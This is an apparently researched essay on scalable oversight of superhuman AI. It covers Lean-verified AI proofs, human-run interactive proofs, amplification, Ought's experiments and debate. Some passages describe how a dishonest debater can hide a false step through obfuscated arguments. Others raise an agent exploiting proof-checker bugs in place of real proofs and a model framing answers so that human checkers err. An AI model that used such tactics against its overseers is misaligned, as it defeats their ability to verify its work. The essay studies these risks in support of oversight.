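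The work exposed a mistake that human readers had missed. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification, which they had to prove another way. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Even when many experts understand a subject, their reading can be a weaker check than a machine's.

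### A proof nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker got through the entire proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

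No human has read all of the code. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true." Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, according to Alpöge, a written version would run to 60,000 pages, which would take more than 16 years to read at ten pages a day.

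It is too early to say which kind of gap this is. Alpöge thinks most of the material is probably unnecessary, so it may contain a much shorter proof. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* says that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares it to a chess computer's brute-force search. This is weak evidence, because Zador is not a mathematician and made his map of the proof automatically, but it suggests that the obstacle is length more than strange ideas. Mathematicians are trying to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture on it on December 1.

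Strange ideas do seem to be part of the difficulty with another result, the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient method can even slightly improve on the best known approximate solutions. OpenAI released a proof in October, along with hundreds of other papers. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for much of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She called its central construction, a new code that resembled neither of the standard ones, "some alien craziness." To find out what the paper claimed about one component, she had to ask an OpenAI model, which pieced the answer together from passages throughout the text.

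| Result | Who understands the proof | Main reason to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Experts who have gone through it | Expert reading and Lean |
| Invariant subspace counterexample | At least the Anthropic researchers who confirmed it | Expert reading and Lean |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Many specialists, each for a part | Lean, which also covers the faulty step |
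| Unique Games Conjecture | Almost nobody in early October | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Nobody yet | Lean |

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that the last kind of case isn't really a proof, because a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from proofs, but an overseer may only need to know whether a claim is true, and the Lean code is enough for that. Without the insight, though, someone who has accepted the Riemann hypothesis because a proof checker verified it is no better prepared to judge the next claim in number theory, and will need another formal proof for that one.

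### What a person still has to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives a two-line example that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *aⁿ + bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false.

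That slip would do little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. The dangerous errors make a statement easier to prove. The invariant subspace problem was open for Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in the broader family of Banach spaces, which need only lengths. If the Lean statement had been about Banach spaces, the checkers could have accepted a correct proof of something already known. Go Check Yourself therefore unfolded every definition in the statement to confirm that it was about Hilbert spaces.

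For the Riemann hypothesis this step was easy. Experts had long since written the statement into Lean's main library and vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The step is harder for the classification of finite simple groups, because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly outside the vetted library. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The post argues that the best evidence for the definitions is that the theorem has a proof. If one of the groups on the list had the wrong definition, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false. This argument is sensible, but it does not rule out a mistake that made the theorem weaker.

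A reader can also mistake what a file covers. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "has Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

Finally, anyone who relies on a checker has to trust it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spate of bugs that people found with AI's help in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for, though Breitner has not seen an agent do this unprompted. He wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and it was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

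It also matters whether a check is independent of the AI's developer. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, whose model had helped find the proof. The Xena post gives a first-hand account of looking at Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The reviewer's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a larger one. Neither arrangement would be reassuring if the company or its model were under suspicion. For the Riemann proof, however, dozens of people compiled the code separately and got the same exported file.

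So the overseer still needs expertise, but only enough to understand the question. A number theorist can read a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how to prove it, and can teach others to read it. Understanding the question would be harder if a system proved theorems about concepts it had invented, because people would have no earlier meaning to compare the formal statement with.

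### When a person carries out the checks

Outside mathematics, there is often no proof checker, so an overseer has to check the answer. The theory of interactive proofs doesn't allow for the mistakes people make when checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the theory to a person who questions a single model and sometimes gets a check wrong.

They describe each round by two error rates. One is the chance *q* that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The other is the chance that the person gets the check wrong, which is at most 1 − *c* if *c* is the lowest chance of getting it right. In the worst case, every bungled check lets the false claim through. The chance that it passes a round is then at most

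*1 − c(1 − q)*

The person decides in advance on a tolerable risk of accepting a false claim, such as 5%. Each passed check multiplies the risk so far by the bound, and the person accepts the claim once the result is 5% or less. The person rejects the claim if any check fails. Zhang and colleagues prove that the 5% limit holds however the model adapts its answers, as long as the two error rates are correct.

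Suppose the color-blind man loses track of his swaps one time in ten. A bluffer who would pass half the checks if he made no mistakes may pass 55% when he makes these mistakes. Five rounds leave a 5.03% risk that a bluffer passes them all, so he needs six to get below 5%. But each added round also gives him another chance to slip and make a truthful prover seem wrong. The chance that he gets all six rounds right is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so he may reject a true claim almost half the time. If he loses track only one time in a hundred, five rounds are enough, and a truthful prover passes at least 95% of the time.

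Zhang and colleagues show how this works when a person checks a long calculation, the product of two tables of numbers called matrices. A method devised by Rusins Freivalds avoids having to redo the multiplication. To check that *A × B = C*, the person picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones, works out *A × (B × t)* and *C × t*, and compares them. For example, take

*A* = (1 2; 3 4), *B* = (5 6; 7 8), claimed *C* = (19 22; 43 51)

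where a semicolon separates the rows. The last entry of *C* should be 50. If *t* is (1, 1), the two results are (41, 93) and (41, 94), which exposes the error. If *t* is (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the error gets through. Whatever the mistake, at least half of the possible columns reveal it, so *q* is at most one-half.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a person who redoes the whole multiplication of 20-by-20 matrices gets it right 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong answer. Five of the shorter checks reduce that risk to 3.3%, and a correct answer still passes at least 91% of the time. Four checks would be too few to keep the risk of accepting a wrong answer within a 5% limit, and six would be too many to keep the risk of rejecting a right one within a 10% limit.

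These results depend on guesses about how reliable people are. If the full multiplication were half as taxing as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would meet both limits too. They have not tested the scheme on people, and they point out that an average success rate from an experiment would not be enough, because the bound has to hold even when a model presents its answers in a way that makes the person more likely to make a mistake.

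The other example shows how much the value of random checks depends on the structure of the task. A model generates a ten-session conference timetable and a claim that it has no conflicts. The timetable must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once. If only one requirement fails, a random spot check has a 1% chance of finding it. If a person gets 90% of checks right, it would take 332 passed checks to bring the risk of missing the failure below 5%, and almost nobody would complete that many without a mistake. Going through all 100 requirements once would be much easier. In the matrix test, one wrong number affects half of all possible checks, but a clash in the timetable affects only the check that looks for it. Interactive proofs are powerful because they convert problems where an error affects few checks into problems where it affects many, and people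 know how to do that only for problems they can state exactly.

Free questioning gives no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues examined runs in which one language model defended an answer and a weaker one challenged it freely. On GPQA Diamond, the weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers and 15% of its incorrect ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% to 9% of cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the important steps. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the same exam. Gemini accepted 73% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong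 ones.

### Advice that comes without a certificate

Much of what people might want from a superhuman system has no certificate. Suppose a coastal city asks whether to build a sea wall or move its low-lying districts inland over the next 80 years. An overseer can check the answer's arithmetic and look up the tide records it cites. But whether the advice is good depends on how the climate, the economy and the residents behave for decades, and nobody can check that now. Even after 80 years, the city would have seen the result of only the option it chose.

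Checking the parts of the advice doesn't solve this. The organizer wrote down a complete list of requirements for the timetable before questioning the model, but no such list exists for the sea wall. The advice could pass every check and still be bad because it left out something nobody thought to ask about. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude contested judgments, creative work and questions about people's preferences from their guarantees. These overlap heavily with the fuzzy tasks for which Cotra proposed sandwiching.

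An overseer could build a formal model of the coast and have a computer prove that the wall is the better choice in that model. Someone would still have to check that the model resembles the coast, much as someone has to check that the formal statement in a Lean proof matches the intended theorem. Experts could do this for the Riemann hypothesis by reading a definition, but for the coast they would have to know most of what made the advice hard to judge in the first place.

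### Training models to give checkable answers

Where people can check a model's answers, developers can try to train the model to make checking easier. In 2021, Anil and colleagues proposed *prover-verifier games* for this. A strong model, the prover, learns to give solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can recognize as correct. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried a version of this on grade-school math problems. They trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it in one for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and in the other for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The verifier learned from both kinds of solution.

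Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder for people to follow. Training against the small verifier made the honest solutions easier to check, including for people working under time pressure, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

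Most adults can solve the problems in this experiment, so the performance lost by requiring answers the verifier can follow could be quite different for superhuman work. The loss might be small if the prover could always find a readable route to the same answer, but large if the best answers depend on long searches or unfamiliar concepts. In the second case, a developer who imposed the requirement would give up much of what made the system worth using. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid the requirement if their competitors don't impose it.

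Zhang and colleagues describe a later approach, Self-Proving Models (Amit and colleagues, 2025), which learn to prove to a fixed verifier that each answer is correct. The verifier must rarely accept a wrong answer, whatever the model does, so it protects the user even from a badly trained model, whose answers will fail verification more often. But someone must first write the verifier, which requires the task to already have an exact test of correctness.

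Another option is to train one model to solve problems as well as it can and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form people can check. Mathematicians are attempting something similar by hand with the proofs of 2026. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants the profession to put more effort into digesting proofs, until each result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof." In the meantime, mathematicians can rely on Lean, but a city waiting for a readable argument about its sea wall would have nothing comparable.

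## Dividing a task into steps a person can judge

Nobody can check the advice about the sea wall as a whole, but the advice depends on smaller questions, such as how fast the sea will rise and what a kilometer of wall costs. If people can judge the answer to each question, or can keep splitting the questions until they can, the overseer may never need to understand all of the advice at once.

### How iterated amplification works

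The best-known plan of this kind is *iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed for tasks that no single person can perform or judge. It starts with a person, *H*, and a model, *X*, that learns to answer questions. When *H* gets a hard question, *H* breaks it into subquestions, has copies of *X* answer them, and combines the answers. *X* then learns to imitate what this team produces. Four processes run at the same time:

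1. *H* answers questions with help from *X*, and the researchers record every subquestion and every final answer.
2. A second model learns from these records to predict what *H* would ask and how *H* would combine the replies.
3. This imitation of *H*, which is much cheaper than the real one, works with *X* to answer a large number of new questions.
4. *X* learns to give the resulting answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

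At first *X* answers at random, so *H* can answer only simple questions, which *X* then learns to answer. *H* can now answer slightly harder questions by giving *X* the simple parts, and *X* learns to answer those questions too. If *H* asks two subquestions each time and the cycle repeats 20 times, *X* ends up approximating a tree of people with more than a million at the bottom, without anyone having to assemble that tree.

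Christiano and his co-authors give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transit. *H* might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question divides into construction, maintenance and disruption, and maintenance divides again into categories that somebody can estimate from similar projects. Combining the answers also takes value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable. Nobody can score those automatically, so *X* has to learn them from how *H* combines the answers.

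The researchers tried the method on five small computing tasks. In one, *X* gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after a given number of shuffles. For 12 shuffles, the subquestions are where the item is after six and where an item in that position goes after six more. *X* learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to *H* for each task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

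In these experiments, however, a short program took the place of *H*. Christiano and colleagues state that the results do not show whether people can divide up interesting real-world problems.

### What the steps have to add up to

The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of *X* can do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, *X* can still learn from them.

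Overseeing a strong system requires more than this, because the improvements must add up to enough to match the system's abilities, however great they are. If the first round adds 10 points to a score, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, every round helps but the total gain never reaches 20.

In earlier writing on amplification, Christiano calls an ability *reachable* from a starting point if a chain of agents connects the two, with each agent no better than the previous one working with copies of itself. The *threshold of universality* is the level of starting ability above which everything is reachable, given enough steps. The idea resembles universality in computing, where a general-purpose computer is universal but a slightly simpler machine may not be. No human needs to have the model's skill if people are above the threshold, but adding more people won't help if they are below it.

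An overseer also needs to know everything the model knows, or the model could exploit the difference. Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, tries to say exactly what that means. Let *A* be the overseer, perhaps a large team of people with AI assistants, and let *C* be the computation it oversees. Christiano first allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to *C*. From a chess program's moves, for instance, one might infer that it believes a certain line of play wins for Black. *A* then *epistemically dominates* *C* if an observer who learns about both sets of beliefs always goes with *A*'s:

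*E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]*

Here *X* is any bounded quantity, *E_A[X]* is *A*'s estimate of it, *E* stands for the observer's expectations, and *Φ* is any simple fact about what *A* and *C* believe. Suppose the observer learns that *A*'s estimate of sea level rise is 60 centimeters and *C*'s is 90. If *A* dominates *C*, the observer expects about 60, because *A*'s estimate already accounts for whatever led *C* to 90. An overseer is *universal* if it can dominate every computation, ideally while using only slightly more resources than the computation.

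Under the definition, *A* can't dismiss a method just because nobody understands it. If *C* tries out many programs and relies on one that has predicted well, that record is a good reason to trust the program, so *A* has to work out everything the program implies. In Christiano's extreme case, the program simulates a room atom by atom, and the room contains two people, Alice and Bob. *A* would have to translate facts about atoms into facts about Alice. He suggests searching for hypotheses that connect these two kinds of facts, but thinks none of the practical systems he considers would be universal without further ideas.

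A universal overseer could handle all three kinds of gap, including a skill that no human could ever learn. But the definition only sets the standard, and whether any team of people can meet it depends on how tasks can be divided.

### Multiplication, faces and a trillion small sums

Long multiplication is very easy to divide into small steps. To multiply 47 by 86, one person works out 7 × 6 = 42, writes down the 2 and passes on the 4. The next works out 4 × 6, adds the 4 and gets 28, so the first row is 282. Two more people do the same with the 8 and get 376, which stands for 3,760 because the 8 means 80. Adding the rows gives 4,042. Each person needs only the multiplication table and simple addition, and anyone can check a step without seeing the rest.

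Mistakes accumulate across steps. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products, and if people get each one right 99% of the time, they will get all 400 right less than 2% of the time. If three people do every step and the majority answer is used, the chance of getting all 400 right rises to about 89%. This assumes their mistakes are independent, but three copies of one model might well make the same mistake.

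Most people can recognize a friend in a photograph at a glance but can't say how, and so far nobody has found a page of instructions for this like the one for sexing chicks. If each judge saw only one small square of the photograph, none of them would recognize the person, and nobody knows what to ask about each square so that the combined answers would identify the person. Questions about eye color or the width of the nose would leave thousands of candidates.

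Yet a computer can recognize faces, so in one sense the task does divide into easy steps. Suppose a neural network needs 10¹² multiplications and additions to put a name to a photograph. A person doing one a second, day and night, would finish in

*10¹² ÷ 31.6 million seconds per year ≈ 32,000 years*

A million people sharing the work would need about 12 days. Every step would be as easy to check as 7 × 6, and they would end up with a name, but none of them would know why it was the right one. If someone had trained the network to misidentify one particular person, all the sums would still be correct.

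Small steps are therefore not enough. A teacher can explain why the rows in long multiplication add up to the product, so a person who checks the steps has a reason to believe the result. The people doing the network's sums have checked only that it ran as designed.

### Whether ordinary minds add up to an exceptional one

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, argued that amplification would end up in much the same position as those million people. He imagined clever agents who know only arithmetic and live for one day each. By evening, one of them might understand algebra. He asked how a series of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that draws on calculus. He chose this method because, although acceleration gives a person some idea of a second derivative, he knew of no everyday comparison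 that would let someone without calculus design it. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would even invent the wheel.

The agents could still produce the method if they were in effect running a more intelligent program that none of them understood. But their good intentions would then no longer protect anyone, because an agent who doesn't understand the method can't tell whether the system is using it for good or ill. Yudkowsky compares them to the person in Searle's Chinese room, who can't make the room order the food he wants.

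Christiano, whose replies appear alongside the criticism, agreed that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole. He argued that systems become harmful through particular pressures in how people build and train them. He wanted to start with weak agents free of these pressures and combine them in ways that add ability without adding the pressures. He also thought that people, even with little time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided, and he hoped to settle it by experiment.

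How well dividing a task works depends largely on how long each person gets. One commenter on the exchange thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could probably match one scientist working for a year, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one with a week. In a week, a person can learn what the others have found and add to it, but ten minutes may not be enough even to catch up.

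Christiano answered that nobody has to hold all the knowledge. If a theory has to satisfy two constraints, one person can keep track of the first and another of the second. He claimed that people can distribute anything they can write down formally, and that intuition only reaches the same conclusions faster. This is a good answer for calculus, which people have written down, but it is less convincing for recognizing faces. Christiano accepts that a person's brain may store a skill in a form that works only when that brain sees the whole input, and that amplification could not extract such a skill. The system would have to learn it again from data, so the question for him is whether people who had never had the skill could together work out how to learn it.

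In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano invited objections to his approach and named obstacles that he thought might make it fail, including important parts of thinking that are too big to handle in one piece and that nobody can safely break up. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's criticism, he said he expected that within a year or two there would be good demonstrations that people could divide tasks like the optimization example. When someone asked two years later, he reported reasonable progress on easier questions but said it had been much slower than he had hoped.

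### When each person sees only a part

The nonprofit research group Ought tested the idea on people. In one experiment, participants worked on hard programming puzzles in a relay. Each had about ten minutes to read the notes so far, make some progress and write notes for the next person. One puzzle suggested for such a game was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes.

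Participants' accounts of the relay are mostly discouraging. One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole ten minutes reading it. They made good progress when the notes contained a specific request, such as finding a fast way to test whether a number is prime, because that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. Another participant said people kept repeating one another's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone.

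The relay was a harsh test because participants worked one after another and had little practice in dividing problems for strangers. In amplification, each person can ask a question and wait for the answer. Still, the relay shows that people can use much of a short turn just finding out what others have done.

A second experiment, which Ought (2020) describes in detail, was closer to what an overseer would do. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then backed the claim with smaller claims, and each smaller claim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against the smaller claims. Each judge saw only one step and decided either whether the quotations supported a smaller claim or whether the smaller claims, if true, supported the main one. The main claim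 passed only if the judges accepted every step.

Without any argument, judges could not tell true claims from false ones. With the full arguments, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. They were therefore correct on 69% of the claims, compared with 51% if they had rejected every claim. However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' opinions after seeing the results, and three other rules it lists were correct on 67%, 59% and 55% of the claims. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and the experiment could not show that dividing an argument into more steps improved the result.

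The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats," which sounds like teenagers, but meant immature adults. This was clear only from remarks scattered through the review, so it was hard to show in a short quotation. In another case, the smaller claims showed that the reviewer was glad a banned film was spreading, but not that he or she was glad because of its political message. Judges overlooked the missing evidence, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations.

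Some true claims failed for a related reason. One reviewer conveyed a good opinion of a film through a paragraph describing its scenes, and people could see that opinion in the whole paragraph but not in any single sentence. Ought expected larger arguments and freer rebuttals to help, which is plausible, but this experiment didn't test it. The reviews were only a page long, and any of the judges could have read them in a few minutes, so the gap between the judges and the experts was very easy to close.

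John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argues that nobody should have expected otherwise. Companies have always had good reasons to divide up mental work, but he thinks they do it badly because it is hard to coordinate people and to find clean boundaries between their jobs. In one of his examples, which is close to sandwiching, a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business write a contract together. Wentworth expects it to be worse than one a business owner with legal training would write alone, even though both people are honest and the missing knowledge is teachable. He accepts that assembly lines and markets divide work well. But a general method for overseeing AI would have to divide nearly every problem that comes up, and one important problem it couldn't divide could be enough to make it fail.

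He also worries that in a very large tree of people, a persuasive error from far down could reach the top even if everyone meant well, because each person passes on the messages that seem most important.

Other researchers replied that human organizations are a poor guide because employees compete for credit and promotion, while copies of one model need not. They added that a good procedure for dividing work would be worth years of effort if every copy could then use it. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal.

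Christiano and colleagues cite human organizations, which often do far better than any individual, as evidence for the opposite view. Both observations can be true. Colleagues on a successful project usually spend months learning about it and about one another's jobs, so each understands far more than the part they are working on. Their success supports dividing work among people who share a lot of context, but it is little evidence for dividing work among people who have ten minutes and a page of notes. Dozens of AI agents can divide an enormous job when a proof checker tests every piece, as in the Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, but that worked because every piece had an exact statement, which the claims about film reviews lacked.

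### Asking specialists what the answer is not

Another way to divide the work is by field. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider questions that span several specialties and that no single expert can answer with confidence. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. Each specialist looks at the whole case and answers one narrow question about it, so nobody has to find a chain of steps.

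In their scheme, each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer is in that specialist's field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the correct answer. If not, they have ruled out one answer.

The answers that specialists rule out are enough to estimate how often a model is right. Let *q* be the share of these questions on which the model avoids the option that the specialist rejected. A model with accuracy *A* always avoids it when it is right. When it is wrong, it still avoids it *K* − 2 times out of *K* − 1, because the rejected option is a random one of the wrong answers. Working backward from *q* gives

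*A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)*

With four options, a model that avoids the rejected one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Someone guessing at random would avoid it 75% of the time, for which the same formula gives 25%, the correct accuracy for random guessing.

Each rejection tells the researchers less than a right answer would, so they need more of them. To match the precision of *n* right answers takes

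*n × (1 + (K − 2) ÷ A)*

rejections. With four options and a model that is right 70% of the time, that is about 386 rejections for every 100 right answers. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it is 7,100.

Yin and colleagues checked the estimates on standard tests whose answers they already knew. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent as measured with every right answer, as estimated from rejections alone, and as estimated from rejections plus a small number of right answers.

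| Test | All right answers | Rejections only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| MedQA | 92.7 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| GPQA | 59.5 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| MATH | 44.2 | 41.1 | 44.9 |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 83.9 | 81.4 | 83.9 |

Most of the estimates are close, but the one for GPQA is not, probably because GPQA has few questions. The method did worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports, where the model had to pick one of 16 industries. Rejections alone gave an estimated accuracy of about 11%, with a typical error of 16 points, while a sample of right answers gave an estimate of 19%. On a larger set of such reports, these estimates were 27% and 22%.

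The rejections also helped improve systems. Yin and colleagues had programs search for better ways of organizing language models to answer questions, and scored each attempt by rejections instead of right answers. On GPQA, mathematics and medical abstracts, the resulting systems beat ones that people had designed.

No specialists took part. The researchers generated the rejections from the known answers, so every rejection was correct, whereas real specialists would sometimes rule out the right answer. The formula magnifies such mistakes. If 5% of the rejections fall on the right answer, a perfect model appears to be right 85% of the time with four options and only 25% of the time with 16. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling mistaken or biased rejections, but did not test them here.

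The scheme also measures a model's overall accuracy, but it doesn't tell an overseer whether to trust a particular answer. It can work when the model knows more than any one specialist, as long as the right answer lies within some specialist's field. If a patient has a disease that no one has described, every specialist can truthfully say that it is outside their field, and the right answer isn't among the options.

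## Debate when the judge lacks a text and when the judge lacks a skill

After a question is divided into parts, someone still has to find the part that is wrong. In debate, a second AI does this. Two models argue about an answer, each trying to expose the weakest step in the other's case, until the dispute narrows to a small claim, which a human judge rules on.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. Neither debater lists every argument for and against each place, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through has in effect conceded.

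Debate training is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues hope that models will learn to be honest because lies lose debates. This depends on what they call their central claim, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie."

### One path through a large argument

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can tell whether one small number is prime, but doesn't have time to check the whole list. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half, and her two figures must add up to seven. She says four in the first half and three in the second.

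Bob knows the second half has only two, so he challenges it. Alice says there are two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the first count, and Alice says there is one from 9 to 10 and one from 11 to 12. Bob challenges the count for 9 to 10, and Alice has to say that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but a false total always leaves her with a false count for at least one half.

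This debate took four rounds to cover 16 numbers, and 30 rounds would cover more than a billion. In general, if every claim rests on *b* smaller claims and the argument is *d* levels deep, the number of claims at the bottom is

*bᵈ*

and a debate follows a single path of *d* steps to one of them. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, the judge follows six steps instead of checking a million claims. One path can be enough because Bob chooses it, and he has every reason to go where Alice's case is weakest.

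For the same reason, a beginner can judge a contest between two superhuman Go programs. Beginners can't tell whether a move is good, but they can watch the programs play on and count the score at the end. So debate could, in principle, help people oversee a skill that no human could learn.

Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, the large class that interactive proofs also cover, a fast judge can reach the right answer through a debate of manageable length if both sides play perfectly. A judge who just checks finished answers can handle only problems in NP, the class of problems with short certificates.

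The judge in the theorem is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. The debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move. They also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't expose. Developers can arrange equal strength fairly easily by having a model debate a copy of itself.

For debate to work, every false answer must have a flaw that the opponent can trace to something the judge can assess. The judge doesn't have to learn what the debaters know. Irving and colleagues consider a dispute about one line of a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. If the line follows from the previous ones by simple logic, the judge may be able to check it without knowing what the technical terms mean. But people usually can't reason about difficult concepts by applying rules mechanically. A judge who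 had never heard of probability couldn't tell whether the debaters had combined several pieces of evidence correctly, and a superhuman system might rely on methods as foreign to us as probability would be to that judge.

Debate also shares a limit with dividing tasks, because some of a model's judgments, such as recognizing a face or intuiting which approach to a problem will work, may not break down into smaller claims.

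### An error that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems. The researchers found ways to stop several kinds of cheating, such as evading questions or changing the meaning of a word halfway through. They could not stop what they called *obfuscated arguments*, in which the dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the argument contains an error, but neither knows where.

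Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem using a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a quick way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. Suppose she divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he can only guess which one, and Alice divides whichever range he picks into ten again. After six levels, the chance that he guessed right every time is one in a million.

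Dishonest debaters can hide a false step in an argument on almost any subject. To defend a false claim *F*, they pick a statement *A* that seems as likely to be true as false, then assert both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*." Exactly one of these is false whether or not *A* is true, but nobody knows which. A slightly more elaborate version splits each statement again and again, until the one false claim is hidden among thousands of true ones.

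The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones may be long too. In both cases one debater says that the whole argument holds, the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere, and any step the judge checks is probably fine. Barnes and her colleagues could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no easy way to tell them from honest ones. (Dividing a task among copies of a model has a similar weakness, since one of the subquestions may be one that no copy can answer.)

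The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob could find the factor. With real debaters, Barnes and her colleagues concluded, people could trust an argument only if it was short enough for random checks to find a single error, or if only many errors could make its conclusion wrong. They thought many important decisions could not rest on such arguments.

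### Betting on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only estimates how likely the answer and each subclaim are to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. The process repeats, and a human judges the last claim directly.

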